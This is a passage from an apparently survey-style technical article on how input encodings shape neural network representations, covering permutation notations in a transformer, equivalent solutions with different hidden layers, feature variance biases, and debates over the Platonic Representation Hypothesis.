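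Venkatesan and colleagues found that combining networks trained on different charts improved accuracy on some datasets. The gain may come from each chart helping a network pick up something different, but combining networks often improves accuracy even when they all receive the same input.

### One permutation in six notations

In *PermuFormer*, Kvinge (2026) trained a single 75-million-parameter transformer on permutations of 2 to 11 items, written in six notations. The 39.8 million training examples include translating between notations, computing properties of permutations and combining permutations. Kvinge's running example is the permutation that sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2, and swaps 4 and 5.

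| Notation | The example | What is easy to read from it |
|---|---|---|
| One-line | 3 1 2 5 4 | Where each item goes |
| Cycle | (1 3 2)(4 5) | Number of cycles: 2 |
| Inversion vector | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | Length: the entries add up to 3 |
| Lehmer code | (2, 0, 0, 1, 0) | Length: the entries add up to 3 |
| Reduced Coxeter expression | s₂s₁s₄ | Length: there are 3 factors |
| RSK | rows 1 2 4 and 3 5; rows 1 3 4 and 2 5 | Longest increasing subsequence: the first row has 3 entries |

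The length of a permutation is the number of pairs that appear in the wrong order in one-line notation, here 3 before 1, 3 before 2 and 5 before 4. Entry i of the inversion vector counts the numbers larger than i that come before it. Entry i of the Lehmer code counts the numbers after position i that are smaller than the number at that position. The factor sᵢ swaps i and i + 1, and the rightmost factor acts first. The Robinson–Schensted–Knuth (RSK) algorithm turns a permutation into two grids of numbers with the same shape.

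Unlike many of the chart networks, this model clearly learned its tasks. According to the model card for *PermuFormer*, ACDRepo's public release of the model, a later checkpoint gave exactly the right output on 98.4% of 2,560 evaluation examples. Kvinge found that RSK was the hardest notation for the model, especially in tasks that combine permutations.

### When a property becomes readable

For many properties, the model learned to write an intermediate result before its answer. For instance, it lists the sizes of the cycles before giving the number of cycles. Kvinge trained linear probes on the activations after each of the model's 12 layers, at five stages between the end of the prompt and the start of the answer.

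The notation affected how early the probes could predict a permutation's properties. When the input was in cycle notation, they could predict the number of cycles well from the end of the prompt, but with other notations they could do so only much later. Likewise, when the input was in RSK notation, they could predict the length of the longest increasing subsequence early. These comparisons use the best of the 12 layers at each stage, so they show when a property is readable but not in which layer.

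Properties also differed in when they became readable. Averaged over notations, length was readable before the model had written anything, but parity, which is just whether the length is even or odd, became readable only once the model was writing its intermediate result. The order of a permutation, which is the number of times one must repeat it to get back to the start, became readable gradually, and probes still explained only about 80% of its variance after the intermediate result.

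A permutation's length determines its parity, but a linear probe can predict length well and still get parity wrong. Among random permutations of 11 items, length has a standard deviation of about 6.4. A probe that explained 95% of this variance would still have a typical error of 1.4, and an error of 1 flips the parity. Even and odd lengths also alternate, so no single threshold on length separates them.

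The output format also helps explain why parity appears late. For parity tasks, the intermediate result is the length, which the model writes as a single token. Each number has its own token, so the model can find the parity with a table lookup. Kvinge suggests that writing the intermediate result may make parity easier to learn, and notes that parity could be present earlier in a form that linear probes can't read.

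### Similarity between notations

To compare the notations, Kvinge wrote the same 100 permutations of nine items in all six, inserted them into four tasks and recorded the activations after the sixth layer at the first token the model generated. The CKA between the activations for one-line notation and those for the other notations depended heavily on the task.

| Task | CKA with one-line notation |
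|---|---|
| Bruhat comparison (whether one permutation precedes another in a standard partial order) | Close to 1 for every notation |
| Inverse | Highest for Lehmer code, inversion vector and Coxeter expression |
| Commutator (a combination of two permutations and their inverses) | Highest for Lehmer code and cycle notation |
| Multiplication by sᵢ on the right | Below 0.5 for every notation |

Kvinge concludes that the model has no universal representation of permutations, and conjectures that its representations are specific to the task, matching across notations in some tasks but not others.

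The tasks also require different outputs, which could explain some of this pattern. In a Bruhat comparison, the first generated token is the same marker for the intermediate result in every notation. The model then has to either start a chain of permutations or report that none exists, and this choice determines the yes-or-no answer. If most of the variance at that point reflected this choice, CKA would be close to 1 even if nothing else matched. For an inverse or a product, the model has to answer in the notation of the input, so its next tokens differ between notations.

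The small sample may also inflate the CKA scores. On 100 inputs, unrelated random activations with 768 coordinates would have an expected CKA of 0.88. The model's activations probably vary in far fewer effective directions, which would lower this figure, but a permutation null is needed to measure by how much. Some notations are also less independent than others. A permutation usually has several reduced Coxeter expressions, and the training data always use the one that a program derives from the Lehmer code. This may help explain why the Coxeter and Lehmer notations behaved alike in the inverse task.

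Kvinge also made two-dimensional maps of the activations for 1,000 permutations in the inverse task, using UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. One-line notation gave a handful of large clusters, Coxeter expressions many fragments, and Lehmer codes seven uniform clusters. In all three maps, permutations with similar lengths tended to be near one another, as did those that avoided a certain pattern. Kvinge takes this as a sign that local geometry is fairly stable across notations while global geometry can vary substantially.

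The evidence for this is only visual. UMAP is designed to preserve neighbourhoods, but the arrangement of its clusters is much less reliable, as Kvinge acknowledges. Two notations could also each place permutations of similar length together, even if no permutation had the same neighbours in both. Counting how many neighbours each permutation keeps when the notation changes would test the claim directly.

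### Separate models and one shared model

Kvinge describes *Permutations as a testbed for studying the effect of input representations on learning* (Scullen, Brown and colleagues, 2025) as the earlier study closest to this analysis. It trained a separate model for each pair of notation and task. Performance with a given notation could change significantly with the number of examples and the architecture, but with enough examples, models learned most tasks in any notation.

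Kvinge's results with small training sets are consistent with this. For each notation, Kvinge fine-tuned the pretrained model on two new tasks and also trained the same architecture on them from random weights. One task was to detect whether a permutation avoids the pattern 1342, meaning that no four entries, read left to right, have the same relative order as 1, 3, 4, 2. The other was to compute mHeight, a number that depends on every occurrence of the pattern 3412.

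| Task | Starting weights | Best notation | Worst notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding 1342 | Random | 86.6% (one-line) | 68.6% (cycle) |
| Avoiding 1342 | Pretrained | 90.1% (Lehmer code) | 77.7% (cycle) |
| mHeight | Random | 98.9% (one-line) | 55.2% (cycle) |
| mHeight | Pretrained | 96.4% (inversion vector) | 85.2% (cycle) |

Pretraining narrowed the gap between notations, most of all for mHeight. It is unclear how much of this came from training on all six notations, because pretraining also included many related tasks, such as detecting the pattern 3412. Pretraining a model on the same tasks in a single notation would help separate the two effects.

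Whether models trained on different notations learn the same method seems to depend on the task. Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne (2026), in *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning*, trained small transformers on permutations written in different notations, then compared the models by using probes and similarity measures and by removing attention heads. The models that computed the length of the longest increasing subsequence converged on similar internal computations. Those that computed other properties varied more, and some used algorithms specific to their notation.

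Agreement between separate models is better evidence that the task shapes the representation than agreement within a shared model, because nothing forces separate models to share anything. A shared model uses the same weights for all its notations, which pushes their representations into alignment, and PermuFormer was also trained to translate between every pair. Differences within a shared model are more informative than differences between separate models, provided the required outputs are the same, because they persist despite that pressure.

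With a shared model, a researcher could also train a probe for length on permutations in cycle notation and test it directly on Lehmer codes. Kvinge does not report this test. Unlike the CKA scores, it would show whether the model represents length along the same direction in both notations.

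## Equal behaviour with different representations

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have very different hidden layers. So different hidden layers don't prove that two models, such as models trained on different notations for permutations, compute different things.

### One function, many hidden layers

Take a network with two linear layers. The first multiplies the input x by a matrix W, and the second multiplies the resulting hidden activations by a matrix V, so the output is VWx. Now choose any invertible matrix G, and replace W with GW and V with VG⁻¹. The output becomes

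VG⁻¹GWx = VWx,

which is the same as before. But the hidden activations have changed from Wx to GWx, and the inner product between the activations for two inputs x and x' is now

x^T W^T (G^T G) W x'.

If the activations span the hidden space, the Gram matrix stays the same only when G is orthogonal. Stretching the inputs before training contributes a similar factor, A^T A, and can change what the network learns. If the hidden layer is stretched after training and the next layer undoes the stretch, only the geometry of the hidden activations changes.

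Suppose two networks receive the values 0 to 3 as pairs of bits and have to output both bits. One network triples the first bit in its hidden layer, the other triples the second, and each output layer divides the tripled bit by three. The two networks compute the same function, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.22, and RSA with Euclidean distances and a Pearson correlation gives −0.38. Conversely, changing only the output weights V gives a different function with an identical hidden layer.

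### Four classes of solution

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error, and sorts these solutions into four overlapping classes.

| Solution | What it minimises, besides training error | Does the training data fix the hidden Gram matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | No |
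| Least-squares | The squared entries of the product VW | No |
| Minimum representation norm | The squared hidden activations plus the squared output weights | Yes |
| Minimum weight norm | The squared weights of both layers | Yes |

Their main example has 16 items, such as a pea, at the ends of a tree's branches. Each item's input is a vector of 16 random numbers. The 31 outputs give the item's place in the tree. For example, a pea is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable, but not an animal. The input vectors contain no information about the tree, so the network can learn the hierarchy only from the targets.

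The 16 input vectors are linearly independent, so a first layer can map them to any 16 points in the hidden space. If those points are also linearly independent, an output layer can map them to any targets. Braun and colleagues used this to find a solution whose table of hidden activations shows an elephant when displayed as an image. The network still solved the task, but the similarities between its hidden activations did not reflect the hierarchy.

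The two minimum-norm solutions leave no such freedom, apart from rotations and reflections. Let X be the table of inputs and T the table of targets, with one row per item, and let M = VW be the overall map. For linearly independent inputs, the hidden Gram matrices are

(TT^T)^(1/2) for the minimum representation norm, and

X(M^T M)^(1/2)X^T for the minimum weight norm.

The first formula doesn't contain X, so the hidden layer shows the hierarchy however the items are encoded. The second contains X, so the hidden layer shows a mixture of the hierarchy and the accidental similarities between the random input vectors. With one-hot inputs, X is the identity and the two formulas agree. Braun and colleagues prove the same for whitened inputs.

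The two-bit network shows where the trace of the encoding comes from. Suppose the first input bit is three times its usual size, and the network has to output both bits at their usual size. The two weights along the first bit's path must multiply to 1/3. Minimising the sum of their squares makes them equal, at about 0.58 each, so the first bit's hidden activation is 3 · 0.58 ≈ 1.73. The second bit needs weights of 1 and 1, so its activation is 1, and the hidden layer keeps a stretch of √3. Minimising the representation norm instead does not penalise the first-layer weights, so the network can shrink the first bit back to the same size as the second.

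### What selects a solution

We cannot tell these hidden layers apart by measuring how well the network generalises, because the network's outputs depend only on the product VW. Robustness to input noise also depends only on VW. Selecting for it favours least-squares solutions, but their hidden layers can still be almost arbitrary.

With noise in the weights, by contrast, an error in the first layer passes through the output weights, and an error in the output layer is multiplied by the hidden activations. If the noise is suitably scaled, the expected damage therefore depends on the squared output weights plus the squared hidden activations. Braun and colleagues prove that only minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise this damage. In the two-bit network, tripling one bit's hidden activation from the level that minimises the damage makes that bit's share of it 4.6 times as large.

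This would explain why hidden layers often reflect the task, if training favours robust weights. Training may favour them because of the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a few random examples. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, explain a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) that treats this noise as a small penalty on the squared gradients of individual examples. For a two-layer linear network with equally noisy labels for every output, the penalty is a weighted sum of the squared output weights and squared hidden activations. It therefore selects the same geometry as noise in the weights, up to overall scale.

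The theorem covers deep linear networks trained on the same labels, with inputs that differ by any invertible linear map. Under the theorem, all their hidden layers end up with the same Gram matrix, up to scale, regardless of which of these input encodings each network uses or how wide and deep it is. Ziyin and Chuang report that experiments with linear networks confirmed the result.

The conditions are restrictive, though. The labels must contain noise that is independent of the inputs. If a network can fit every label exactly, all the gradients are zero at every solution, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them. The theory also predicts that re-encoding the labels changes the hidden layers, but Ziyin and Chuang note that nobody has tested this.

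Weight decay without SGD noise brings the trace of the input encoding back. If an encoding stretches one feature by a factor c, and the task is again to output the features at their original size, hidden layer i of a linear network with D layers keeps a stretch of

c^((D − i)/D).

With two layers and c = 3, this gives √3, as in the two-bit example. With ten layers, the first hidden layer keeps a stretch of 2.69 and the ninth keeps only 1.12. Two encodings could therefore look different in early layers and nearly the same in late ones, even though the networks compute the same function.

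The starting weights can matter as well. *From Lazy to Rich* analyses two-layer linear networks with whitened inputs that start with V^T V − WW^T = λI, where I is the identity. Gradient descent with very small steps preserves this difference. A pattern that the network must learn with strength s then ends up with a hidden variance of √(s² + λ²/4) − λ/2. For two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, this gives:

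| Starting weights | Variance of the strong pattern | Variance of the weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Larger in the first layer (λ = −10) | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| Balanced (λ = 0) | 4 | 1 |
| Larger in the output layer (λ = 10) | 1.4 | 0.1 |

All three networks learn the same function. The hidden layer mostly keeps the even spread of the inputs when the first layer is large, and exaggerates the difference between the two patterns when the output layer is large.

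### Comparisons and nonlinear networks

To see how this affects comparisons, Braun and colleagues let linear networks drift at random among equivalent solutions. RSA scores involving least-squares solutions varied unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions were stable, but a minimum-weight-norm network and a minimum-representation-norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function. Linear regression predicted one hidden layer from another only slightly better, on average, when the functions were the same, and its accuracy depended more on the classes of the two solutions.

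There are fewer ways to change a ReLU network's representation without affecting its output, because most matrices G give a different result when applied before the ReLU than after it. But a researcher can still rescale or duplicate units, or add idle units whose outgoing weights are zero. If the idle units' incoming weights are random, they roughly preserve the geometry of the inputs, as an untrained layer does, so enough of them could hide what the network learned and distort a comparison of encodings.

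Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST handwritten digits. They then adjusted it until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any image in the training set. In a separate test, networks with rescaled, duplicated or idle units lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to the weights, as the linear theory suggests. The altered networks in both experiments were constructed, so they show what is possible rather than what training usually produces. The original network, trained from small starting weights, had a hidden geometry that reflected the digit classes.

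Different training methods can also lead to very different hidden layers. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines small networks that each draw one image by turning a pixel's coordinates into its colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search, and another was trained with SGD to draw the same skull. Images of each hidden unit's activity look very different in the two networks. Changing individual weights varied the picture in more meaningful ways in evolved networks than in SGD-trained ones. The inputs cover every pixel, so the two skull networks' behaviour matches completely, but the example is tiny and the search methods differ in many ways.

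### Easy and hard features

Even within one network, the variance devoted to a feature can be a poor guide to its role. Lampinen and colleagues showed this in a 2024 experiment with networks that each received 32 binary inputs, most of them irrelevant, and had separate outputs for two properties. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was the parity of four others (whether their sum is odd). They measured each property's share of the variance by using its value to predict the activations with linear regression.

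The network learned the easy property almost immediately, but the share of variance this property explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard property. By the end, the easy property explained about ten times as much variance as the hard one.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning. When the researchers trained the network on the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another part arose because a network can compute a nonlinear property in many ways, which give different hidden activations. For example, it can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". To allow for this, the researchers predicted the activations from a one-hot code for all 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs, which captures any function of those inputs. When they used this measure and trained the hard property first,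 the gap disappeared.

In networks that reported two easy and two hard properties, those present in 10% of the examples also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, properties that the model had to report earlier in its output sequence generally took up more variance near the output.

The preference for easy features is not universal. When networks were trained to report an object's colour, texture and shape, colour (the easiest to learn) accounted for the most variance in convolutional networks, but shape (the hardest) accounted for the most in residual networks (ResNets). In fully connected networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the hard property accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

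These differences affect the usual tools for analysing representations. Recovering the hard property took at least four principal components, and adding more easy outputs pushed it into later ones. RSA was also misleading, because two networks that each computed hard properties could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones.

The variance can still matter when new classifiers are trained on the hidden activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained such classifiers to predict a label that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. When both properties were strong predictors, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. This fits the earlier result that gradient descent learns fastest from stretched features. A feature's variance may therefore be a better guide to what a later classifier will learn than to what the network already computes.

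There is similar evidence from larger models. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that after the third block of GPT-2, two of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance. Keeping eight dimensions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised the model's perplexity to 3,441, making it as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3,441 equally likely tokens. The low-variance directions were evidently essential, though this doesn't show that the high-variance ones were unimportant. The paper's explanation is unconvincing. It defines importance as variance times sensitivity and finds that sensitivity is roughly the same in every direction, so importance should be as concentrated as the variance, but the paper concludes that importance is spread out.

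### How an encoding makes a feature easy or hard

Whether a feature is easy to compute depends on the input encoding. When the input is two bits, a linear readout can recover either bit but cannot compute whether they differ. A second encoding keeps the first bit and replaces the second with a bit that is 1 when the original two differ. This encoding carries the same information, but a linear readout can now get whether the original bits differ from a single input. The original second bit is now harder to recover, because computing it requires an XOR of the two new inputs.

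The same trick can swap the easy and hard properties in the main experiment of Lampinen and colleagues. Suppose all 32 inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Replace one of the four inputs relevant to the hard property with the parity of all four. Then replace the input that gives the easy property with the parity of itself and three irrelevant inputs. Every original input can still be recovered, and the new inputs are still independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the originally hard property is now a single input, and the originally easy one is the parity of four.

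This is exactly the original experiment with the two outputs swapped, so the property that used to account for about 5% of the network's variance should now account for over half. An analyst who ranked the two properties by variance would reach opposite conclusions about two networks that give the same answer for every item. A one-hot code for the 16 patterns of the four relevant inputs would instead make the parity of those inputs a linear function of the code.

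For this reason, a change in variance after a change of encoding is weak evidence that the network's function has changed, though it may be good evidence about how the network learned that function.

### Partial and complete understanding

In their 2025 essay, Lampinen and colleagues conclude that analysing representations can give a partial understanding of a system but may not give a complete one. A network that computes both an easy and a hard property looks very similar to one that computes only the easy property. The similarity is real, because both compute the easy property, but it doesn't show that they compute all the same things. They also worry about a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on strong signals because those are the easiest to find.

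The essay doesn't seem to have drawn a direct published reply, but it discusses several objections. One is that "bias" is the wrong word, since easy and hard features require different computations. The essay is sympathetic to this view but argues that the differences bias researchers' conclusions whatever we call them.

Changing the similarity measure may not solve the problem. In the 2024 experiments, RSA gave similar results with cosine distance and Euclidean distance. A measure that ignores variance altogether, such as CCA, overweights noise instead. In the network with two outputs, only two directions of the last hidden layer affect the output.

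Methods that reconstruct the activations have the same problem. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set, typically minimise the squared reconstruction error. A reconstruction that explained 95% of the variance could therefore lose the hard property entirely. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats "a decoder can recover this feature" and "the reconstruction preserves the model's behaviour" as claims that need separate evidence.

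Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but they can't show that the list of features is complete. Besides the problem of choosing targets by their variance, the essay warns that a strong intervention on one feature may hide the effect of another, so a researcher might think the first was the only cause. The essay recommends first describing a system's behaviour thoroughly, then checking which behaviours the known features don't explain. This would work well in the small network, because an analyst who had found only the easy property would see that one of the two outputs remained unexplained. It is much harder for a language model, because nobody can list all its possible behaviours.

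Even homomorphic encryption, the essay's extreme case, has orderly intermediate results. Decrypting the internal state at each step would reveal the matching step of an ordinary calculation, though only an analyst with the key could do this.

Separate systems often have similar representations, which is surprising if representations can differ this much without affecting behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The systems may share only their easiest features, which dominate the similarity scores. Or real constraints, such as efficiency or the dynamics of learning, may push different systems towards the same solution. One way to test the first explanation would be to remove the easy features from both representations and see whether the rest still match.

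## Evidence that representations agree across encodings

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different objectives and different kinds of training data are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the world behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. The paper predicts that as models grow, networks trained on photographs and networks trained on text will come to arrange scenes in similar ways. If they do, the form of the input may matter less than the experiments with charts and permutations suggest.

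Pictures and captions do not encode exactly the same information, since nobody can compute either exactly from the other. This matters for both the theory and the measurements.

### Shared nearest neighbours

Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each picture, they listed the ten closest pictures according to the vision model and the ten closest captions according to the language model. Their score is the average share of items that appear on both lists. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

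Language models that predicted text better scored higher. The highest score was 0.16, meaning that even the best pair shared only 16% of their neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations.

### The argument for convergence

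The mathematical part of the argument assumes a world of discrete events, which each sensor maps one-to-one to observations. A learner is trained to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. At the optimum, the inner product between the representations of two observations equals the co-occurrence measure that word embeddings approximate, plus a constant. A one-to-one relabelling doesn't change how often events occur together, so a learner trained on images and one trained on words learn the same Gram matrix.

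The proof treats each observation as a label, much as one-hot encoding does, so it doesn't use the geometry of the inputs. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the one-to-one assumption already makes the co-occurrence table identical for every sensor. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose information and that a picture can hardly express a belief in free speech.

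The Platonic Representation Hypothesis offers three conjectures for why representations in real networks would agree. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve only a few, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and deep networks prefer simple solutions. Agreement must depend largely on the preference for simplicity, because fixing what a network must compute doesn't by itself fix its representation. Braun and colleagues' network, for example, solved its task perfectly with an elephant in its hidden layer.

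### Correcting for width, depth and layer search

Gröger and colleagues rechecked the result with 204 pairs of vision and language models. They used shuffled inputs to correct for layer width and for the search over layers, and measured how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability before and after the correction. The correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that score depends only on the number of neighbours and inputs, not on a model's width.

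Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that responds only to distances between nearby points, and found no agreement after correction. So models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the CKA trend. The correction compares the best real score over all layers with the best shuffled scores. Shuffled CKA is highest in layers with a large participation ratio, which are not necessarily the layers with the best real score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and a large model's is 0.50, with shuffled thresholds of 0.10 and 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the order reverses. If the large model's 0.50 came from a pair of layers with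 a threshold of only 0.10, correcting that pair alone would give 0.44.

In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting the maximum across layers changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in corrected CKA kept its original sign. It is therefore still unclear whether the overall geometry converges. The evidence for agreement on neighbours is stronger, but it depends on the scale at which neighbours are compared.

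### Coarse and fine agreement

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, a fairly coarse neighbourhood. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested larger collections. With 15 million items, the share of neighbours common to vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still thousands of times the chance level, but pairs of vision models or pairs of language models kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in similarly large collections. When the neighbourhood stayed at 1% of the collection, the score for vision and language hardly changed.

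The previous section suggested that separate systems might share only their easiest features. Koepke and colleagues ran a related test on ImageNet photographs with long captions. The RSA score between vision and language was 0.75 when they used only the three leading directions of each representation, and it fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The added directions were not just noise, because with them included, vision models still agreed with each other, as did language models.

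Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Their figures complicate this slightly, because RSA between the two kinds reached 77–85% of the level between vision models within single ImageNet classes, compared with 51–58% for all images together. If most of the disagreement were about fine detail, we would expect the percentage to be lower within classes.

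They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original upward trend on reasoning benchmarks. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace at least part of this to the Wikipedia captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 on those captions and 0.66 on careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 after another model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so how clean the text is seems to matter more than how long it is. Scores on a mathematics benchmark did not correlate significantly with agreement.

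Herbst and colleagues also found that, on good captions, separately trained vision and language models shared over 30% of their neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. CLIP, which learned from matched images and captions, scored lower than the best of these vision-language pairs. A score of 0.3 can therefore reflect substantial agreement. On the Wikipedia data, about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, although the language models had 1,536 to 5,120.

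The dispute is partly about which similarities deserve attention. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, the senior author of the original paper, said that science looks for universals. Alexei Efros, a co-author of the paper by Koepke and colleagues, replied that the Wikipedia pictures and captions were designed to contain very similar information, unlike most data.

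### Correcting for unreliable captions

The corrections for width and depth lower the scores, but single captions bias them in the other direction. Two people describing the same picture mention different things, and a language model's representation reflects those differences as well as the scene. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, separates the two by using several captions of each scene. Let B be the covariance of the average representations of scenes, and W the covariance among captions of the same scene. Then

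observed CKA = corrected CKA · A_image · A_text, with A = ‖B‖ / ‖B + W/r‖,

where r is the number of observations averaged and each A uses the B, W and r of its own side. A equals 1 if every observation of a scene gives the same representation. The formula assumes that the quirks of separate observations are uncorrelated.

Kutlu compared a large vision model, DINOv2-g, with 16 language models on photographs with five captions each and video clips with 20 captions each. Almost all the unreliability came from the text. The table gives the range of CKA for 11 of the language models. The other five, from the BLOOM family, scored lower throughout.

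| Data | One caption | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.27–0.52 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Video clips | 0.10–0.27 | 0.44–0.56 |

Correction also changed the ranking of the models. On the video clips, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters had a corrected CKA of 0.516 and a text reliability of 0.577, while a language model with 6.9 billion parameters had a corrected CKA of 0.546 and a text reliability of 0.350. If the reliability of the video side is about 0.9, their uncorrected scores are 0.27 and 0.17. The sentence encoder scored much higher before correction because it responded more consistently to different captions, although its average representations matched the vision model slightly less well.

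The formula passed a demanding test on the video clips, in which Kutlu used two captions per clip to predict the CKA for averages of 6, 12 and 18 other captions. The mean error was at most 0.004. In a similar test on the photographs, the error exceeded the preset tolerance.

The corrected agreement on photographs was close to the agreement between vision models. DINOv2-g's best match in another vision family scored only 0.058 higher than the average of three large language models. But the correction removes the quirks of individual captions, but not omissions that all captions share. The corrected scores also don't consistently support convergence with scale. In one model family, corrected CKA fell slightly with size on the video clips. And because CKA emphasises directions with high variance, representations can have a high corrected score and still disagree about details.

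Comparisons between models of molecules come closer to isolating a change of encoding. According to The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal picture*, MIT researchers compared 59 scientific models and found similar representations of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models took molecules as input in the form of strings, others took them as three-dimensional coordinates, and others took protein sequences. The similarity is impressive because the models also differed in architecture and task. But similar molecules may have similar encodings in every format, so comparisons with untrained models are as important here as they were for charts.

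### Hard tasks and minimal networks

Yamins and Nayebi try to prove that such agreement is unavoidable under certain conditions. Their contravariance theory builds on the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions.

Their main theorem assumes that two networks' activity, measured as each unit's total before the activation function, matches at two adjacent layers up to a linear map and a shift. In a ReLU network, each unit puts a bend in the next layer's response where its total crosses zero. A linear map that loses no information cannot remove a bend, so the two networks must bend in the same places. Each unit that causes a bend in one network therefore has a partner in the other that differs only in scale.

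This applies only to units that the task uses, meaning that the data fall on both sides of the unit's bend and the next layer receives its output. Let m be the smallest number of used units with which the layer can solve the task to a given accuracy. If the layer has d units, the theorem guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of them match. For a task that needs 50 units, the guaranteed share is 100% in a layer of 50 but only 5% in a layer of 1,000.

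A further theorem explains why adjacent layers might match. If two networks match at their last layer and have no redundant units, the match spreads backwards through the earlier layers, except for a set of weights with zero volume. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". Image classifiers trained from different seeds provide some experimental support. Their activity was close to linearly related before each activation function, less so after it, and close again in the next layer.

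Real networks may not meet the theorem's conditions. Large networks usually have spare units, and training might favour the exceptional weights that the theorem excludes. Yamins and Nayebi leave both questions to future work. Small mismatches can also grow from each layer to the one before it. If each layer can double the error, the bound on the squared error grows by a factor of 1,024 over five layers.

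Two networks can also give the same answers without their last layers matching. For example, two networks can add modulo 113 perfectly using entirely different frequencies. Their scores for the possible answers are then uncorrelated waves, and no linear map turns one set of scores into the other.

Changing the input encoding can also prevent two networks' first layers from matching. Suppose one network receives two bits, a and b, coded as −1 or +1, and another receives a and the product ab. A first-layer unit can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The only such sums both networks can compute involve a alone, so if all their first-layer units matched, neither network could use b. On any task that depends on b, some first-layer units must therefore differ, however similar the later layers are.

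Yamins and Nayebi find that, in transformers, individual units inside the attention and MLP parts can match. The residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer, has no preferred units, so the theory predicts that it matches only up to a linear map.

### Invariance before task structure

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, studied when this kind of agreement appears during training. They used a reservoir of 500 units, which is a fixed random recurrent network, and trained only a layer of ten units that reads from it. The task was to predict the next step of a chaotic system with three underlying variables. They varied five settings, such as how quickly past inputs fade from the reservoir, over 100 combinations.

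The invariance in the paper's title is to the network's settings, not to the form of the input. The paper does test the trained networks on new rotations of the same chaotic systems, which is the closest it comes to changing the encoding, but that test also measures invariance to the settings.

Their measure of invariance is

Λ = 1 − I(settings; F(V)) / I(settings; F(X)),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. F(X) summarises the reservoir's activity, and F(V) is how much the learned representation reveals about the three underlying variables. Both information terms allow for differences in the input sequence and the trainable layer's starting weights. If Λ is 1, F(V) reveals nothing about the settings.

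Λ rose from 0.78 to 0.96, completing half of that rise by about epoch 8 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A second measure, Ψ, compares how well the representation predicts its own future with how well the individual reservoir units predict it. Ψ fell at first, then rose, completing half of its rise around epoch 40. When the researchers scrambled the order of the prediction targets, Λ still rose to about 0.85 but Ψ did not recover, so much of the early invariance evidently doesn't depend on learning the task.

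However, Λ is a weak test of agreement because it compares only the amount of information about the underlying variables, so two representations with quite different geometries can count as the same. Ψ was also negative throughout, so only its changes are informative. Repeating this experiment with several input encodings in place of the reservoir settings would be a useful way to test whether the effect of the encoding disappears early in training.

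### Same features, different compressibility

Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking vs. Learning*, also compare networks that reach the same result by different routes. According to the subtitle, the networks have the "same features" but "different encodings". They use "encodings" to mean how compactly the weights hold the features, since the inputs have the same form throughout.

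Researchers varied the size of the starting weights so that some networks generalised steadily and others grokked. One task was to classify grids of magnetic spins as ordered or disordered. In both kinds of network, every unit in the final layer followed the energy of the grid, although the researchers had designed the task to favour that feature.

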